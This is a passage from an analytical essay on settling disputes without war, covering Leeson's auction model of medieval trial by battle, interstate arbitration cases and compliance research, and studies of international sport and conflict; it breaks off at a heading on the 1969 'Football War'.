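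In his model, if the claimant spends x on a champion and the holder spends y, the claimant wins with probability x/(x + y). Each party knows what the land is worth to the other and chooses the amount that leaves it best off. If the land is worth V to one party and v to the other, they spend a total of Vv/(V + v), which is always less than either valuation. With values of 100 and 60, they spend about 23.4 and 14.1, a total of 37.5. The party that values the land more wins 62.5% of the time. In an ordinary auction it would always win, but it would have to pay 60 to outbid its rival.

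Economists also use a stricter kind of all-pay auction, in which the higher bid always wins. In Leeson's model, by contrast, a cheap champion can beat an expensive one. The same values can illustrate the stricter auction. If either party always made the same bid, its rival would bid slightly more or drop out. In equilibrium, the party with the value of 100 picks a bid at random between 0 and 60 and pays 30 on average. The party with the value of 60 bids nothing 40% of the time and otherwise also picks at random between 0 and 60, so it pays 18 on average. Expected spending totals 48. The party that values the land more wins whenever its rival bids nothing and half of the remaining times, or 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time.

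Neither party can improve on this. If the weaker bidder bids b, it wins with probability b/60, so its expected gain is 60 × b/60 − b = 0 for any b. If the stronger bidder bids b, it wins with probability 0.4 + b/100, so its expected gain is 40 for any bid up to 60.

Leeson compares procedures by adding total spending to the expected loss from the land going to the party that values it less. Here the expected loss is 40 times the probability of that outcome.

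| Procedure, with values of 100 and 60 | Total spending | Higher-valuing party wins | Expected loss from the wrong winner | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 60 | 100% | 0 | 60 |
| Leeson's model of trial by battle | 37.5 | 62.5% | 15 | 52.5 |
| All-pay auction that the higher bid always wins | 48 | 70% | 12 | 60 |

The totals for the two auctions are equal for any pair of values. Leeson's case for battle therefore depends on upsets, because both sides have less reason to spend heavily when the better champion can lose. In his model, the saving outweighs the extra mistakes as long as the lower valuation is more than half the higher one.

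This method counts each pound paid to a champion as a pound of harm, although the payment only transfers money. The harm comes from the false claims that the payments encourage, and nobody knows how many of those each pound produced. Leeson points out that few people kept a champion on permanent retainer, as they might have if they had feared false claims. He concedes that they may have been unable to afford one, or may have found champions easy to hire when needed. The king also remained involved in disputes that could go to battle, since claimants bought their writs from him and litigants who settled paid him a fee.

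### How often the champions fought

Once both sides had hired champions, each could judge the strength of the other's, so little private information remained. A settlement would spare both sides the risk of losing everything. Leeson therefore predicts that most cases would have been settled.

Some trials by battle ended in a settlement. In the reign of Henry II, Juliana and Godfrey de Shobnall were disputing a piece of land in Staffordshire and came to terms after their champions had entered the arena. Juliana received one acre and twenty shillings at once, and Godfrey kept the rest for life, after which it would pass to her. In another twelfth-century case, the champions of a prior and a knight named Edward fought until both sat down, neither daring to attack. The prior, unaware that Edward's champion had gone blind during the fight, agreed with Edward that the knight should keep the land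 and pay nineteen shillings a year.

When parties settled at the last moment, the judges might still ask the champions to exchange a blow or two for the spectators. Leeson counts this entertainment as a benefit of the system.

Leeson bases his overall settlement rate on Russell, who found 598 English cases between 1200 and 1250 that mention trial by battle. The parties formally pledged to fight in 226 of them, and champions fought in 123. Leeson concludes that litigants settled nearly 80% of the time. But more than half of the 598 cases never reached a pledge, and 54% of those that did ended in a fight. Leeson notes that cases with no recorded fight were not always settled, because a party might have died or failed to appear, or the record of the fight might be lost.

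Russell also classed 82 of the fights as criminal and 38 as civil, so most had nothing to do with land. He gives no such breakdown for the 598 cases, so the settlement rate for land disputes is unknown. All the cases date from after 1179, when people who held disputed land could already choose a jury, so those who still chose battle may have been unusual. The legal historian Frederick Pollock thought a battle fought to the end was "a rare exception" in land cases. He may well be right, but Russell's count is weak evidence for it.

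The settlements also raise a difficulty for the theory. If land was so hard to transfer that judges had to find the right owner the first time, Juliana and Godfrey should not have been able to divide a field, attach a cash payment and arrange who would have it next. Perhaps a bargain made in court was easier to defend against lords and heirs than a private sale. But then any lawsuit would have let people trade land, and it is less clear why the procedure had to identify the party who valued it more.

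### Wealth, God and the jury

A rich litigant can outspend a poor one who needs the land more. Leeson replies that courts seem to have barred battle between people of very different rank, that a poor litigant might have borrowed, and that a lord might have helped a productive tenant. Leeson is not sure that anybody lent money for champions. The bar on unequal opponents is the most convincing reply, but the two abbots who disputed fishing rights were of equal rank, and one of them still tried to buy up the market for champions.

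Even between equals, the party willing to spend more may not have the right to the land. Leeson accepts this because he defends trial by battle only for cases that the evidence could not settle. His central claim, that land tended to go to whoever valued it more, remains untested. No data survive on what litigants generally spent on champions, and two fees and a few anecdotes are too little evidence to show which litigant would have farmed the land better.

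Many people at the time may have believed that God decided the result. Champions had to swear that their employer was in the right and that they carried no hidden charms, which would be strange if everybody regarded the fight as an auction. A litigant who knew he was lying might have settled because he feared God rather than because the other side had the better champion, and the records of settlements would look the same in either case. Still, Leeson has good reason to doubt that faith explains everything. People who were confident of God's judgement had no need to hire a champion like William of Copeland, who was so feared that, according to Russell, the mere sight of him could frighten an opponent out of contesting a claim.

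In 1179, Henry II's council at Windsor allowed the holder of disputed land to choose the verdict of twelve local knights instead of a battle, and most holders did. Leeson connects this to the market for land. Between about 1175 and 1200, landholders largely stopped needing the consent of lords and heirs to sell. A court's mistakes therefore became easier to correct through sales, and trial by battle, an expensive way of avoiding those mistakes, was no longer worthwhile. By the end of the thirteenth century, trial by battle over land was rare.

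The dates also fit a simpler explanation. The council gave the choice to the holders, who presumably cared about keeping their land, not about the efficiency of the land market. A holder with a good claim would rather explain it to twelve neighbours than stake it on a fight with clubs. The same king's reforms also helped free up the land market, so there is little hope of separating the causes from a single decline in one country.

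Trial by battle remained legal in some criminal cases until Parliament abolished it in 1819. In 1817 a jury acquitted Abraham Thornton of murdering a young woman, Mary Ashford. Her brother William then used an old right to bring a private prosecution after an acquittal. Thornton threw down a glove in court and offered to defend himself in combat. In *Ashford v Thornton* (1818), the judges reluctantly found that the law still allowed this. William Ashford, who was much smaller than Thornton, declined to fight, and Thornton went free.

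### The duel of honour

Gentlemen also fought duels that no court had ordered. Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, describe how duelling lasted from about 1500 to 1900, mostly among aristocrats. It was illegal, followed strict codes and often began over something trivial. They argue that the duel tested how much a man had invested in his social standing, which outsiders could not easily see. This mattered because political dealings at the time depended on trust between people of the right circle. A man who had invested a great deal would risk his life to keep his standing, while one who had invested little would sooner refuse the challenge and accept the disgrace.

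As a test of standing, it hardly mattered who won a duel, because both men passed by turning up. The duel did not settle who had been right in the original quarrel. This helps explain why duels survived even as they became less deadly, since such a test needs only enough danger to deter the wrong people. It also explains why some people were not allowed to duel, because men outside gentlemen's circles had no standing to prove. Changing tastes could also account for the milder rules, as gentlemen may have become less willing to kill each other over minor insults.

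The result of a duel transferred nothing, so nobody had to make the loser hand anything over. This was also almost true of the Combat of the Thirty, which Blandebourch had recommended on the grounds that it would bring more honour than a joust.

### Who made the loser comply

When a champion won a land case, the king ordered the sheriff in writing to put the winning litigant in possession "without delay". Before a fight, the judges warned spectators that anyone who signalled to a champion or handed him a weapon could lose his lands and go to prison. An English court could award all of a disputed property to one side because a beaten litigant, even one as angry as the Argives were, would have had to fight the king to keep the land.

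No higher authority could enforce the result of a combat between the champions of two armies. The Romans and Albans swore by Jupiter to accept the outcome, but the Alban leader Mettius later broke the agreement. The knights at Barletta exchanged hostages, which was a sensible way to secure a ransom and some horses, but few kings would have given up a crown to get two noblemen back. Charles of Anjou and Peter of Aragon came closest to finding a court, because Edward I ruled Bordeaux and could have supplied a field and a judge, though he had no officials who could enforce the result in Sicily.

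## Arbitration between states: treaties, awards and compliance data

Governments that take a dispute to arbitration have a judge who can rule on who won, which the champions at Thyrea lacked. But the arbitrators have no force of their own to make a losing government give up land or pay what it owes.

### How arbitration works

Arbitration requires the consent of both governments, which either sign an agreement about an existing dispute or have already promised in a treaty to arbitrate future disputes, in which case one of them can invoke it. The arbitrators may decide only the question set by the agreement. Each government usually appoints one or two arbitrators, and a neutral party chooses the rest. After written arguments and a hearing, the tribunal issues an award with its reasons. Both governments have promised to treat the award as binding, but the loser can still break that promise,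 so Powell's comparison between arbitration and a lottery applies here too.

A mediator only makes suggestions, which either side may reject. According to the Carter Center's *Solving Territorial Conflicts*, courts and arbitrators usually concentrate on the law, though they sometimes also consider fairness. Mediators have more freedom and can propose trades that no law requires.

A standing court, such as the International Court of Justice in The Hague, has judges and procedures in place before a dispute reaches it. The winner of a case there can ask the United Nations Security Council to enforce the judgment, but any of the five permanent members can veto enforcement. *Adjudicating and arbitrating boundary disputes* (Parkhomenko, 2022) compares the forums. States give up some control and confidentiality by going to the Court, whereas they can choose the arbitrators if they set up their own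 tribunal.

A state's consent may be decades old by the time a case begins. Many states accepted compulsory procedures when they joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and other members can now use these procedures against them. Oude Elferink (2015), in *International Law and Negotiated and Adjudicated Maritime Boundaries*, found that cases begun by one state alone had become significantly more common. A government can therefore become the defendant in a case it would never have agreed to when the dispute arose.

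### Britain pays for the *Alabama*

In July 1862, during the American Civil War, a warship that a British shipyard had built for the Confederacy slipped out to sea. The American minister in London had warned the British government, which acted too late to stop it. The ship, soon renamed the *Alabama*, captured or destroyed more than sixty northern merchant ships before a Union warship sank it off Cherbourg in 1864.

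The United States argued that Britain, as a neutral, should have stopped the *Alabama* and several other raiders. Senator Charles Sumner went further and blamed Britain for prolonging the war, which implied damages of about two billion dollars. Some Americans were willing to accept Canada as payment.

In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, Britain expressed regret for the ships' escape and agreed with the United States on three rules about the duties of neutrals. Britain denied that these rules had been law in 1862 but let the tribunal apply them, which conceded much of its case in advance. Britain and the United States each named one arbitrator, and the king of Italy, the president of Switzerland and the emperor of Brazil named the other three.

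The arbitration almost collapsed over the size of the claims. In its written case, the United States revived its claim for the cost of prolonging the war, and British ministers threatened to withdraw. In June 1872 the arbitrators announced, without waiting for full argument, that international law did not support such claims. The United States accepted this, and the hearings in Geneva could continue with only the direct losses at issue.

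In September the tribunal awarded the United States 15.5 million dollars in gold. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign and wrote a long dissent. Britain paid the following year. The award was about £3.2 million, less than a twentieth of the British government's annual spending.

Britain also stood to benefit from losing the arbitration. It owned the world's largest merchant fleet, and in its next war American shipyards could have built raiders for its enemies. A precedent against such ships was valuable to Britain, as were better relations with the United States, which bordered Canada.

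### Argentina rejects the Beagle Channel award

Picton, Nueva and Lennox are three small islands near the southern tip of South America. An 1881 treaty gave Chile the islands south of the Beagle Channel, but Argentina and Chile disagreed about where the channel ran at its eastern end. Few people lived on the three islands, which mattered mainly because their owner could claim the surrounding sea, and Argentines had long held that Chile should stay in the Pacific and leave the Atlantic to Argentina.

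In 1971 Argentina and Chile agreed to arbitration. An earlier treaty had made the British Crown the arbitrator, which was awkward because Argentina claimed the Falkland Islands from Britain. The two governments therefore gave the case to five judges of the International Court of Justice, and the Queen could only approve or reject their decision as a whole. In 1977 the judges awarded all three disputed islands to Chile.

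Argentina declared the award null in January 1978. By December its forces were preparing to invade, and Chile had mobilised too. The Argentine junta called off the attack at the last moment, after Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy. In January 1979 both governments asked the pope to mediate and promised not to use force.

The pope's proposal of 1980 left the islands to Chile but gave Argentina rights in the sea around them. Chile accepted it, but Argentina did not. Argentina then lost the Falklands War, and its military government fell. The new civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, held a consultative referendum in 1984, in which about four fifths of voters supported a settlement. The treaty that followed gave Chile the islands and Argentina most of the disputed sea. The Argentine Senate approved it by only one vote. Oude Elferink cites this mediation as a case in which another method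 took over after a legal ruling.

Argentina stood to lose much more than Britain had. Britain paid a single sum of money, while the islands could have affected claims to fish, oil and naval access for generations. The judges also had no power to give one country the islands and the other the sea, because nobody had asked them to. The pope could divide them this way, which let him offer the loser part of what was in dispute.

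The two losing states also differed in their domestic politics. Britain's leaders had signed the treaty themselves and had kept the bill small. Argentina's president in 1977, General Videla, had inherited an agreement made by an earlier government, and he shared power with officers who wanted to fight. Argentina accepted the loss of the Beagle Channel islands only after it had lost the Falklands War and changed its government. The mediation's main achievement was probably to keep the peace with Chile until then.

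### What the compliance data measure

In *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (2007), Mitchell and Hensel compared agreements over territory, maritime areas and rivers in the Americas and western Europe since 1816. States were more likely to comply when an international institution, rather than another third party, had actively helped settle the dispute, particularly if the institution had issued a binding decision. They were also more likely to comply when both rivals belonged to institutions that promote peace.

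Gent and Shannon (2011), in *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management*, describe much evidence that binding settlement is highly effective at ending disputes, but add that states rarely use it. *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006) counts dozens of territorial disputes that governments resolved this way in the twentieth century, a small number for a hundred years of border disputes.

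This rarity makes the success rate hard to interpret, since governments may mostly arbitrate disputes they can accept losing. Suppose there are 100 minor disputes and 100 major ones. Losers honour 95% of settlements in minor disputes and 45% in major ones, with or without an arbitrator. If governments arbitrate 40 of the minor disputes and 10 of the major ones, losers will honour 85% of the awards. In the other 150 disputes, they will honour 65% of the settlements. Arbitration would seem to raise compliance by 20 percentage points even though it had no effect.

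Statisticians can adjust for measurable factors such as the value of the land or the strength of the armies. A government's desire to end a dispute is much harder to measure, and it probably affects both its decision to arbitrate and its willingness to comply.

Some evidence suggests that states also arbitrate disputes that are politically difficult at home. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, Allee and Huth (2006) used statistical models of nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about territorial claims to find out when leaders chose a legal ruling over bilateral negotiation. Leaders were more likely to choose a ruling when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the public cared a lot about the dispute. Allee and Huth argue that a ruling provides "political cover", because a leader who gives up an island after a ruling can blame the judges, while one who gives it up in negotiations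 has chosen to do so.

Simmons (2002), in *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance*, similarly reports that governments that could not get concessions approved at home were more likely to commit to arbitration. Customary courts among the Enga also helped people stop fighting without losing honour. But an award that justifies concessions is useful only to a leader who wants a settlement. The Argentine junta could have justified concessions by citing an award by five international judges, but it chose not to.

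Simmons argues that whether a government complies depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Complying may mean losing valuable territory, but refusing damages its reputation and prolongs the harm from an unsettled dispute. For example, investors avoid waters that two states claim. CNA's *Myanmar v. Bangladesh* makes this point about a 2012 judgment that divided part of the Bay of Bengal. Myanmar did not get everything it asked for, but with a fixed boundary it could invite companies to explore for oil and gas without worrying about Bangladeshi gunboats.

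*Bargaining Power and the Arbitration and Adjudication of Territorial Claims* (Gent and Shannon 2014) models arbitration between rivals who could also fight. In the model, states seek and obey a ruling only if they expect it to reflect their relative strength. Consistent with the model, states were less likely to comply with territorial rulings that required the larger concession from the stronger state.

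As in the earlier calculation about unequal awards, a much stronger state may expect to win more than half of the prize by fighting, and would then refuse an even split from judges who look only at the law. In one exception, the International Court of Justice awarded the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon in 2002. Nigeria, which was much stronger and had troops there, at first objected but withdrew them in 2006 under an agreement the UN helped arrange.

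Researchers also have to decide how long after an award to keep measuring compliance. In a doctoral thesis, Prawer tests the idea that most territorial arbitrations manage a conflict rather than resolve it. The cutoff date can change the result, as in the arbitration between Britain and Venezuela over what is now Guyana. A tribunal drew the boundary in 1899, and a researcher in 1960 would have recorded six decades of compliance, but Venezuela declared the award void in 1962.

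### Rulings as focal points

The legal scholars Ginsburg and McAdams suggest in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004) that states may obey a court that cannot punish them because a ruling can change what each side expects the other to do. Their argument applies to disputes in which each state wants the prize but would rather give way than fight, as in the Hawk-Dove game.

With the payoffs used earlier for the Hawk-Dove game, a Hawk did worse than a Dove once more than a fifth of its opponents were Hawks. Likewise, if a court awards the prize to A, B does better to give way if it thinks A is more than 20% likely to insist. The court therefore only has to convince B that there is a fair chance A will enforce its claim, not that A certainly will.

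By the same arithmetic, A needs more confidence and should insist only if it is more than 80% sure that B will give way. A loser that looks stubborn might therefore keep the prize despite the ruling. A public award helps prevent this because each government knows that the other has read it, and that allies and investors have too.

Ginsburg and McAdams also think rulings reveal facts. Two states may agree that their border follows the deepest channel of a river but disagree about where that channel is. If neutral judges with access to surveys find that it runs along the eastern bank, the eastern state may realise that its claim was mistaken and that its neighbour will now be harder to discourage from pressing its own claim. The judges must be competent and impartial enough for the loser to believe them.

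Neither mechanism works if the prize is so valuable that the loser would rather fight than give way.

Law can serve as a focal point even without a court. In *Bringing Law to the Table*, Huth, Croco and Appel (2013) examined negotiated settlements of territorial disputes since 1945. They argue that international law guides the bargaining when the relevant principles are clear and one state has the stronger legal claim, and that this state then seeks and wins favourable terms. Some states may therefore obey rulings whose terms they would have reached anyway by consulting their own lawyers, and such rulings would raise the compliance rate without having changed much.

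### Mediators who keep secrets

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares a mediator who can only make recommendations with an arbitrator who can enforce a decision. The arbitrator is a theoretical benchmark, since no arbitrator between states has that power. In the paper's model, the mediator can prevent as many wars as the arbitrator.

In a small example, a prize is worth 1 and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each side is either strong or weak, knows only its own type, and thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is strong. A strong side beats a weak one 75% of the time, and two sides of the same type have even chances. A strong side therefore expects 0.6 from fighting a weak rival and 0.4 from fighting a strong one, or 0.52 on average, so it would refuse an equal split. Since at least one side is strong in 64% of pairs, a mediator who always proposed an equal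 split would often fail.

Suppose instead that each side privately tells the mediator whether it is strong, and the mediator follows rules that both sides know:

| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.6 for the strong side three quarters of the time, and an equal split otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split 37.5% of the time, and otherwise gives up, so the two sides fight |

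A weak side gains nothing by claiming to be strong, because its expected share is 0.47 whether it lies or not. By lying, it would get more from weak rivals but would sometimes have to fight a strong one.

A strong side that receives a proposal to split the prize equally cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong. It faces a weak rival and receives this proposal 0.6 × 0.25 = 15% of the time, and it faces a strong rival and receives it 0.4 × 0.375 = 15% of the time. Both kinds of rival are therefore equally likely, so war is worth 0.5 on average, exactly what the mediator has offered. If the strong side had known its rival was weak, it would have held out for 0.6.

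War breaks out only when both sides are strong and the mediator gives up, which happens 0.16 × 0.625 = 10% of the time. An arbitrator with the power to enforce could not reduce this chance, and would give the strong side 0.575 in every unequal pair, the average of the mediator's two proposals. A mediator who announced both sides' reports would have to offer a strong side at least 0.6 against a weak one, and the chance of war would be at least 13%.

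The model assumes that a mediator will really walk away from some wars it could have prevented. If the mediator always made one more attempt, weak sides would have no reason to admit their weakness. Hörner and his colleagues also treat an accepted settlement as final, so their result addresses private information but not the commitment problem that arises when a winner can later use the prize to demand more.

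Arbitration is poorly suited to this kind of secrecy because each side sees the other's arguments and the tribunal explains its decision. The Vatican's mediators mostly met the Argentine and Chilean delegations separately, so they could keep much more confidential. Nobody knows whether this secrecy mattered more than the pope's moral authority or his freedom to offer one side islands and the other maritime rights.

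### Three governments that refuse

In 2013 the Philippines began a case against China under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both had joined. China refused to take part. In 2016 the tribunal found no legal basis for the historic rights that China claimed to resources across most of the South China Sea. China called the award null and void and, according to *International Law Adrift*, "ignored" it. The article describes a hypothetical in which Japan and Vietnam take later disputes with China to permanent courts instead, in case those courts' rulings carry more weight. China's conduct gives little reason to expect that they would. In September 2025 it announced a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, where the tribunal had found that China was unlawfully keeping Filipino fishermen from their traditional grounds.

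India's refusal concerns the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the use of six rivers between India and Pakistan. India suspended its participation in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Kashmir. On 31 August 2026, a court of arbitration unanimously held that the treaty was still binding and the suspension unjustified, according to *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended* (Sam, 2026).

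India rejected the award the same day. According to The Hitavada's *India rejects IWT 'award' by 'illegal' Court of Arbitration* (2026), its foreign ministry said that the World Bank had set up the court in breach of the treaty, that India had never appeared before it, and that the court's rulings would have "no effect" on Indian projects. India lies upstream and can keep building dams without Pakistan's help.

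Venezuela rejects the 1899 arbitral award on its boundary with Guyana, which it regards as fraudulent, and also rejects in advance the International Court of Justice's pending judgment. The disputed land, Essequibo, makes up about two thirds of Guyana. Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2026), stresses that Venezuela signed an agreement in 1905 accepting the boundary on the ground and challenged the award only in 1962, on the eve of Guyana's independence. The stakes have grown since then, and World Oil's *Offshore oil dispute drives Venezuela-Guyana case at International Court* (2026) describes the offshore fields that ExxonMobil is developing as central to the dispute.

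Guyana took the case to the International Court of Justice in 2018. Hearings ended on 11 May 2026, and the Jamaica Observer expected a final ruling early in the new year (*Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice*, 2026). In November Guyana ruled out bilateral talks and promised to abide by the ruling (Jamaica Observer, *Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo*, 2026). Days later Venezuela's president, Delcy Rodríguez, repeated that the country would not recognise any decision by the Court (De La Cruz, *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba and disowns interference*, 2026). Venezuela had still argued its claim at the hearings, apparently because it thought it worthwhile to try to influence the judges.

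All three governments are militarily stronger than the neighbours that brought the cases, as Gent and Shannon's model would predict. All three also deny ever agreeing to let these judges decide. Their opponents rely on treaties that the three governments signed decades ago, before anyone had found Guyana's offshore oil and when China's navy was much weaker. By contrast, Britain agreed to arbitrate the *Alabama* claims only a year before the award, when it already knew roughly what losing would cost.

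## International sport: natural experiments and field trials

A country that loses a football match, like the losing side in an Enga Great War, has nothing to hand over, so getting it to comply is rarely a problem. It is harder to tell whether playing affects the quarrels between the countries.

### Does sport drain off hostility?

The philosopher William James argued in "The Moral Equivalent of War" (1910) that pacifists would fail until they offered young men something as demanding as an army. He had in mind hard labour in mines and on fishing boats, but later writers gave the same role to sport. In a 1988 passage quoted in Liberty Fund's *Nisbet on how violent, contact sports like football redirect people's energies away*, the sociologist Robert Nisbet wrote that boxing, hockey and American football relieved pressures that once had only wars, madhouses and public hangings as outlets.

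George Orwell took the opposite view in December 1945, after the Dynamo Moscow football team's tour of Britain had caused bad feeling. In "The Sporting Spirit" he called serious sport "war minus the shooting". He thought that nationalism had deeper causes than sport but that international matches made it worse.

The anthropologist Richard Sipes tested these two views in *War, Sports and Aggression* (1973). If sport drains off hostility, warlike societies should have less sport. Sipes compared ten warlike societies with ten peaceful ones and found combative sports in nine of the warlike societies but only two of the peaceful ones. If war and sport were unrelated, the probability that at least nine of the eleven sporting societies would be warlike is about 1 in 365. Sipes also found no support for the draining-off theory in a second comparison, which covered several decades of American history.

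The link between combative sports and war is probably real, but it does not show that sport makes people warlike. Warriors may wrestle because it is good training. Sport could even reduce war and still be more common among warlike peoples. Suppose a society would fight ten wars in a generation without sport but fights seven with it, while a peaceful neighbour with no combative sports fights one. The society with sport fights more, even though sport has prevented three of its wars. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to compare similar countries that differ only in how much sport they happened to play.

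### Countries that barely reached the World Cup

Countries that qualify for the football World Cup also differ from those that don't in wealth, population and military strength, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. *Regression discontinuity* compares only cases just above and just below a cutoff. If Switzerland qualifies with 15 points and Portugal misses out with 14, one lucky goal could have reversed their places. Across many such close cases, a difference in how the two groups behave afterwards is probably due to qualifying.

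The political scientist Andrew Bertoli applied this method to World Cup qualification between 1958 and 2010, using 142 countries that had qualified or missed out by no more than two points. He counted the military disputes each country started, because wars alone would have been too rare to analyse. A country started a dispute when it openly threatened, displayed or used force against another state.

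The two groups had similar records beforehand. In the World Cup year, the countries that had barely qualified became much more aggressive, and a gap that large between the groups would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. Their actions were also more severe over the next two years, with a median of 15 compared with 11 for the others, on a scale from 1 (a threat of force) to 20 (starting a war). Leskin, in *World Cup Soccer Linked to Increased International Conflict in New Study*, quotes Bertoli's estimate that going to the World Cup increases a state's aggression about two-fifths as much as a revolution does.

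The effect is surprisingly large for a football tournament, and the true one is probably smaller. A few belligerent governments can move the average in a sample of 142, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate its size. Still, Bertoli found the same pattern among 78 countries that had barely qualified for regional championships or barely missed them. The World Cup effect was also larger where football was the most popular sport, as we would expect if national feeling is the cause.

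The evidence about countries that played each other is weaker. Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017) reports a 56% increase in the likelihood of conflict between World Cup opponents, but the number of pairs with a dispute rose only from nine before the tournament to fourteen afterwards. If those were 23 different pairs, assigning each to "before" or "after" by coin toss would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time.

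Bertoli and George Yin of Swarthmore College also studied trade between countries that met in the group stage. They estimated that playing each other made a fall in trade 12% more likely, or 17% when football was the favourite sport in both countries, according to Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018). A fall in trade is much less serious than a military dispute, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a match makes two countries friendlier.

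None of this shows what would happen without international sport, because the countries that missed the World Cup had also played qualifying matches. But if matches reduced hostility, the countries that went on to play more of them, in front of far larger audiences, should have become calmer.

### National teams and violence at home

Success at football may have the opposite effect inside a country. *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2019) used surveys from 25 countries in sub-Saharan Africa that happened to coincide with 69 important matches. It compared about 37,000 people interviewed in the fifteen days before or after their national team played.

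After a victory, people were 5.3 percentage points less likely to identify more with their ethnic group than with their country, a 37% fall from the average. Trust in other ethnic groups rose by 14 points. Defeats and victories in friendly matches had no detectable effect. People did not become more optimistic about the economy or fonder of the president, so a good mood alone probably does not explain the change.

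The researchers then used near misses, much as Bertoli had, to study violence. They found 109 cases between 1997 and 2015 in which a team could still qualify for the Africa Cup of Nations on the last day of qualifying. The team succeeded in 49 of them. Over the next six months, the countries that qualified had about 9% fewer battles, riots and other violent political events than those that did not. The difference came from a fall in violence in the countries that qualified, not from a rise caused by angry fans in the countries that missed out.

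This second result is disputed. In a 2024 replication, Delpeyrou and Bertoli (Simone Bertoli, not Andrew) reported that 41 of the 109 cases did not fit the study's own selection rules. Correcting the sample made the evidence much weaker, and in several versions of the analysis the effect was no longer statistically significant. Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante replied that most of these "errors" were reasonable choices about how to apply the method, and that their main results survived the proposed changes. An effect of 9% is small enough for such choices to matter, so the study's survey results are more reliable.

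Ivory Coast is a popular example of football bringing peace. The players' public appeals for peace may have helped, but one country's history is not enough to tell how much. Bertoli mentions that the country's civil war was suspended after the national team qualified for the 2006 World Cup. The heaviest fighting had ended before the team qualified, however, and the two sides did not sign their main peace agreement until 2007. War returned after the 2010 election.

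Football could reduce violence at home but increase it abroad, because national feeling can unite citizens and also turn them against foreigners. In the African surveys, dislike of foreign neighbours rose by about 10% after a victory, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. IE University's *Politics on the Podium* describes another study of African football, in which winning strengthened bonds between fellow citizens but worsened attitudes towards refugees.

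### Teammates and opponents

In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa tested what happens when members of groups that distrust each other play on the same team. In 2014 the Islamic State drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in and around Mosul, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams for two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players, randomly assigning it either Muslims or more Christians.

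Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely than those without to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team the next season. Six months after the leagues ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. Some of that last difference came from teammates who kept playing together, but 15% of the mixed teams had also recruited new Muslim players.

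The change did not extend to strangers. Mousa gave players a voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a forty-minute drive away, and invited them to a mixed dinner with their families. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or attend the dinner. They also blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before.

Playing *against* a mixed team had little effect. Referees gave no more yellow and red cards in these matches than in others, and players on all-Christian teams became neither more nor less prejudiced over the season. But in an experiment in India that Mousa cites, Lowe assigned young men of different castes to cricket teams, and facing other castes as opponents did harm. The Iraqi players met under milder conditions than most rivals would, because the Muslims, like the Christians, had fled the Islamic State and made up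 only about a quarter of each mixed squad, and local Christian leaders supported the leagues.

Teammates win or lose together, so each has a reason to want the others to play well, and they have to cooperate for weeks. Opponents meet for only an hour or two, and every success for one is a setback for the other. A national team can turn ethnic rivals into something like teammates, even if most of them only watch. In the African surveys, a victory reduced ethnic identification more when the team was ethnically diverse or when it beat a traditional foreign rival. The second result suggests that some of the unity depended on having an opponent.

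Bertoli has proposed that countries enter tournaments in small regional blocs, so neighbours would play on the same side. Fans might not care much about these teams, but the idea fits the evidence better than arranging more matches between enemies.

### Table tennis in 1971

In April 1971, at the world table-tennis championships in Japan, the American player Glenn Cowan boarded the Chinese team's bus, where Zhuang Zedong, a former world champion, gave him a silk picture. Chinese officials had recommended against inviting the Americans to China, but Mao Zedong overruled them, and within a week the team was in Beijing. The United States and China had been without diplomatic relations since the Communists took power in 1949.

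Well before this, both governments had been looking for a way to talk. In the autumn of 1970, President Nixon asked Pakistan's leader, Yahya Khan, to tell the Chinese that he wanted high-level contact. That December, Pakistan's ambassador brought the White House a reply from the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, welcoming a special envoy to Beijing to discuss Taiwan. The same month, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that Nixon himself would be welcome too. In March 1971, before the championships began, the State Department ended its restrictions on Americans travelling to China.

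The players' visit let the two governments make their contact public. Mao could show his officials and people that Americans were acceptable guests after two decades of hostile propaganda. Nixon could see how voters reacted, and he announced an easing of the trade embargo on the day Zhou received the team. Later that month Zhou renewed the invitation for an American envoy to visit, again through Pakistan, and Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger went secretly to Beijing in July.

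Nothing depended on who won. The Chinese were much stronger players but beat their guests by only 5–3 in the men's match and 5–4 in the women's. Cha and Lim (2026) conclude in *The 2026 World Cup* that the visit sped up Nixon's diplomacy, but that the opening would not have happened without the secret talks. Those talks let the two governments cooperate while their dispute over Taiwan remained unsettled.

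Cricket played a similar part in February 1987, when Indian and Pakistani troops had massed along the border and Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, went to watch a match in Jaipur. The two governments had already agreed to begin withdrawing the troops.

### The 1969 "Football War"

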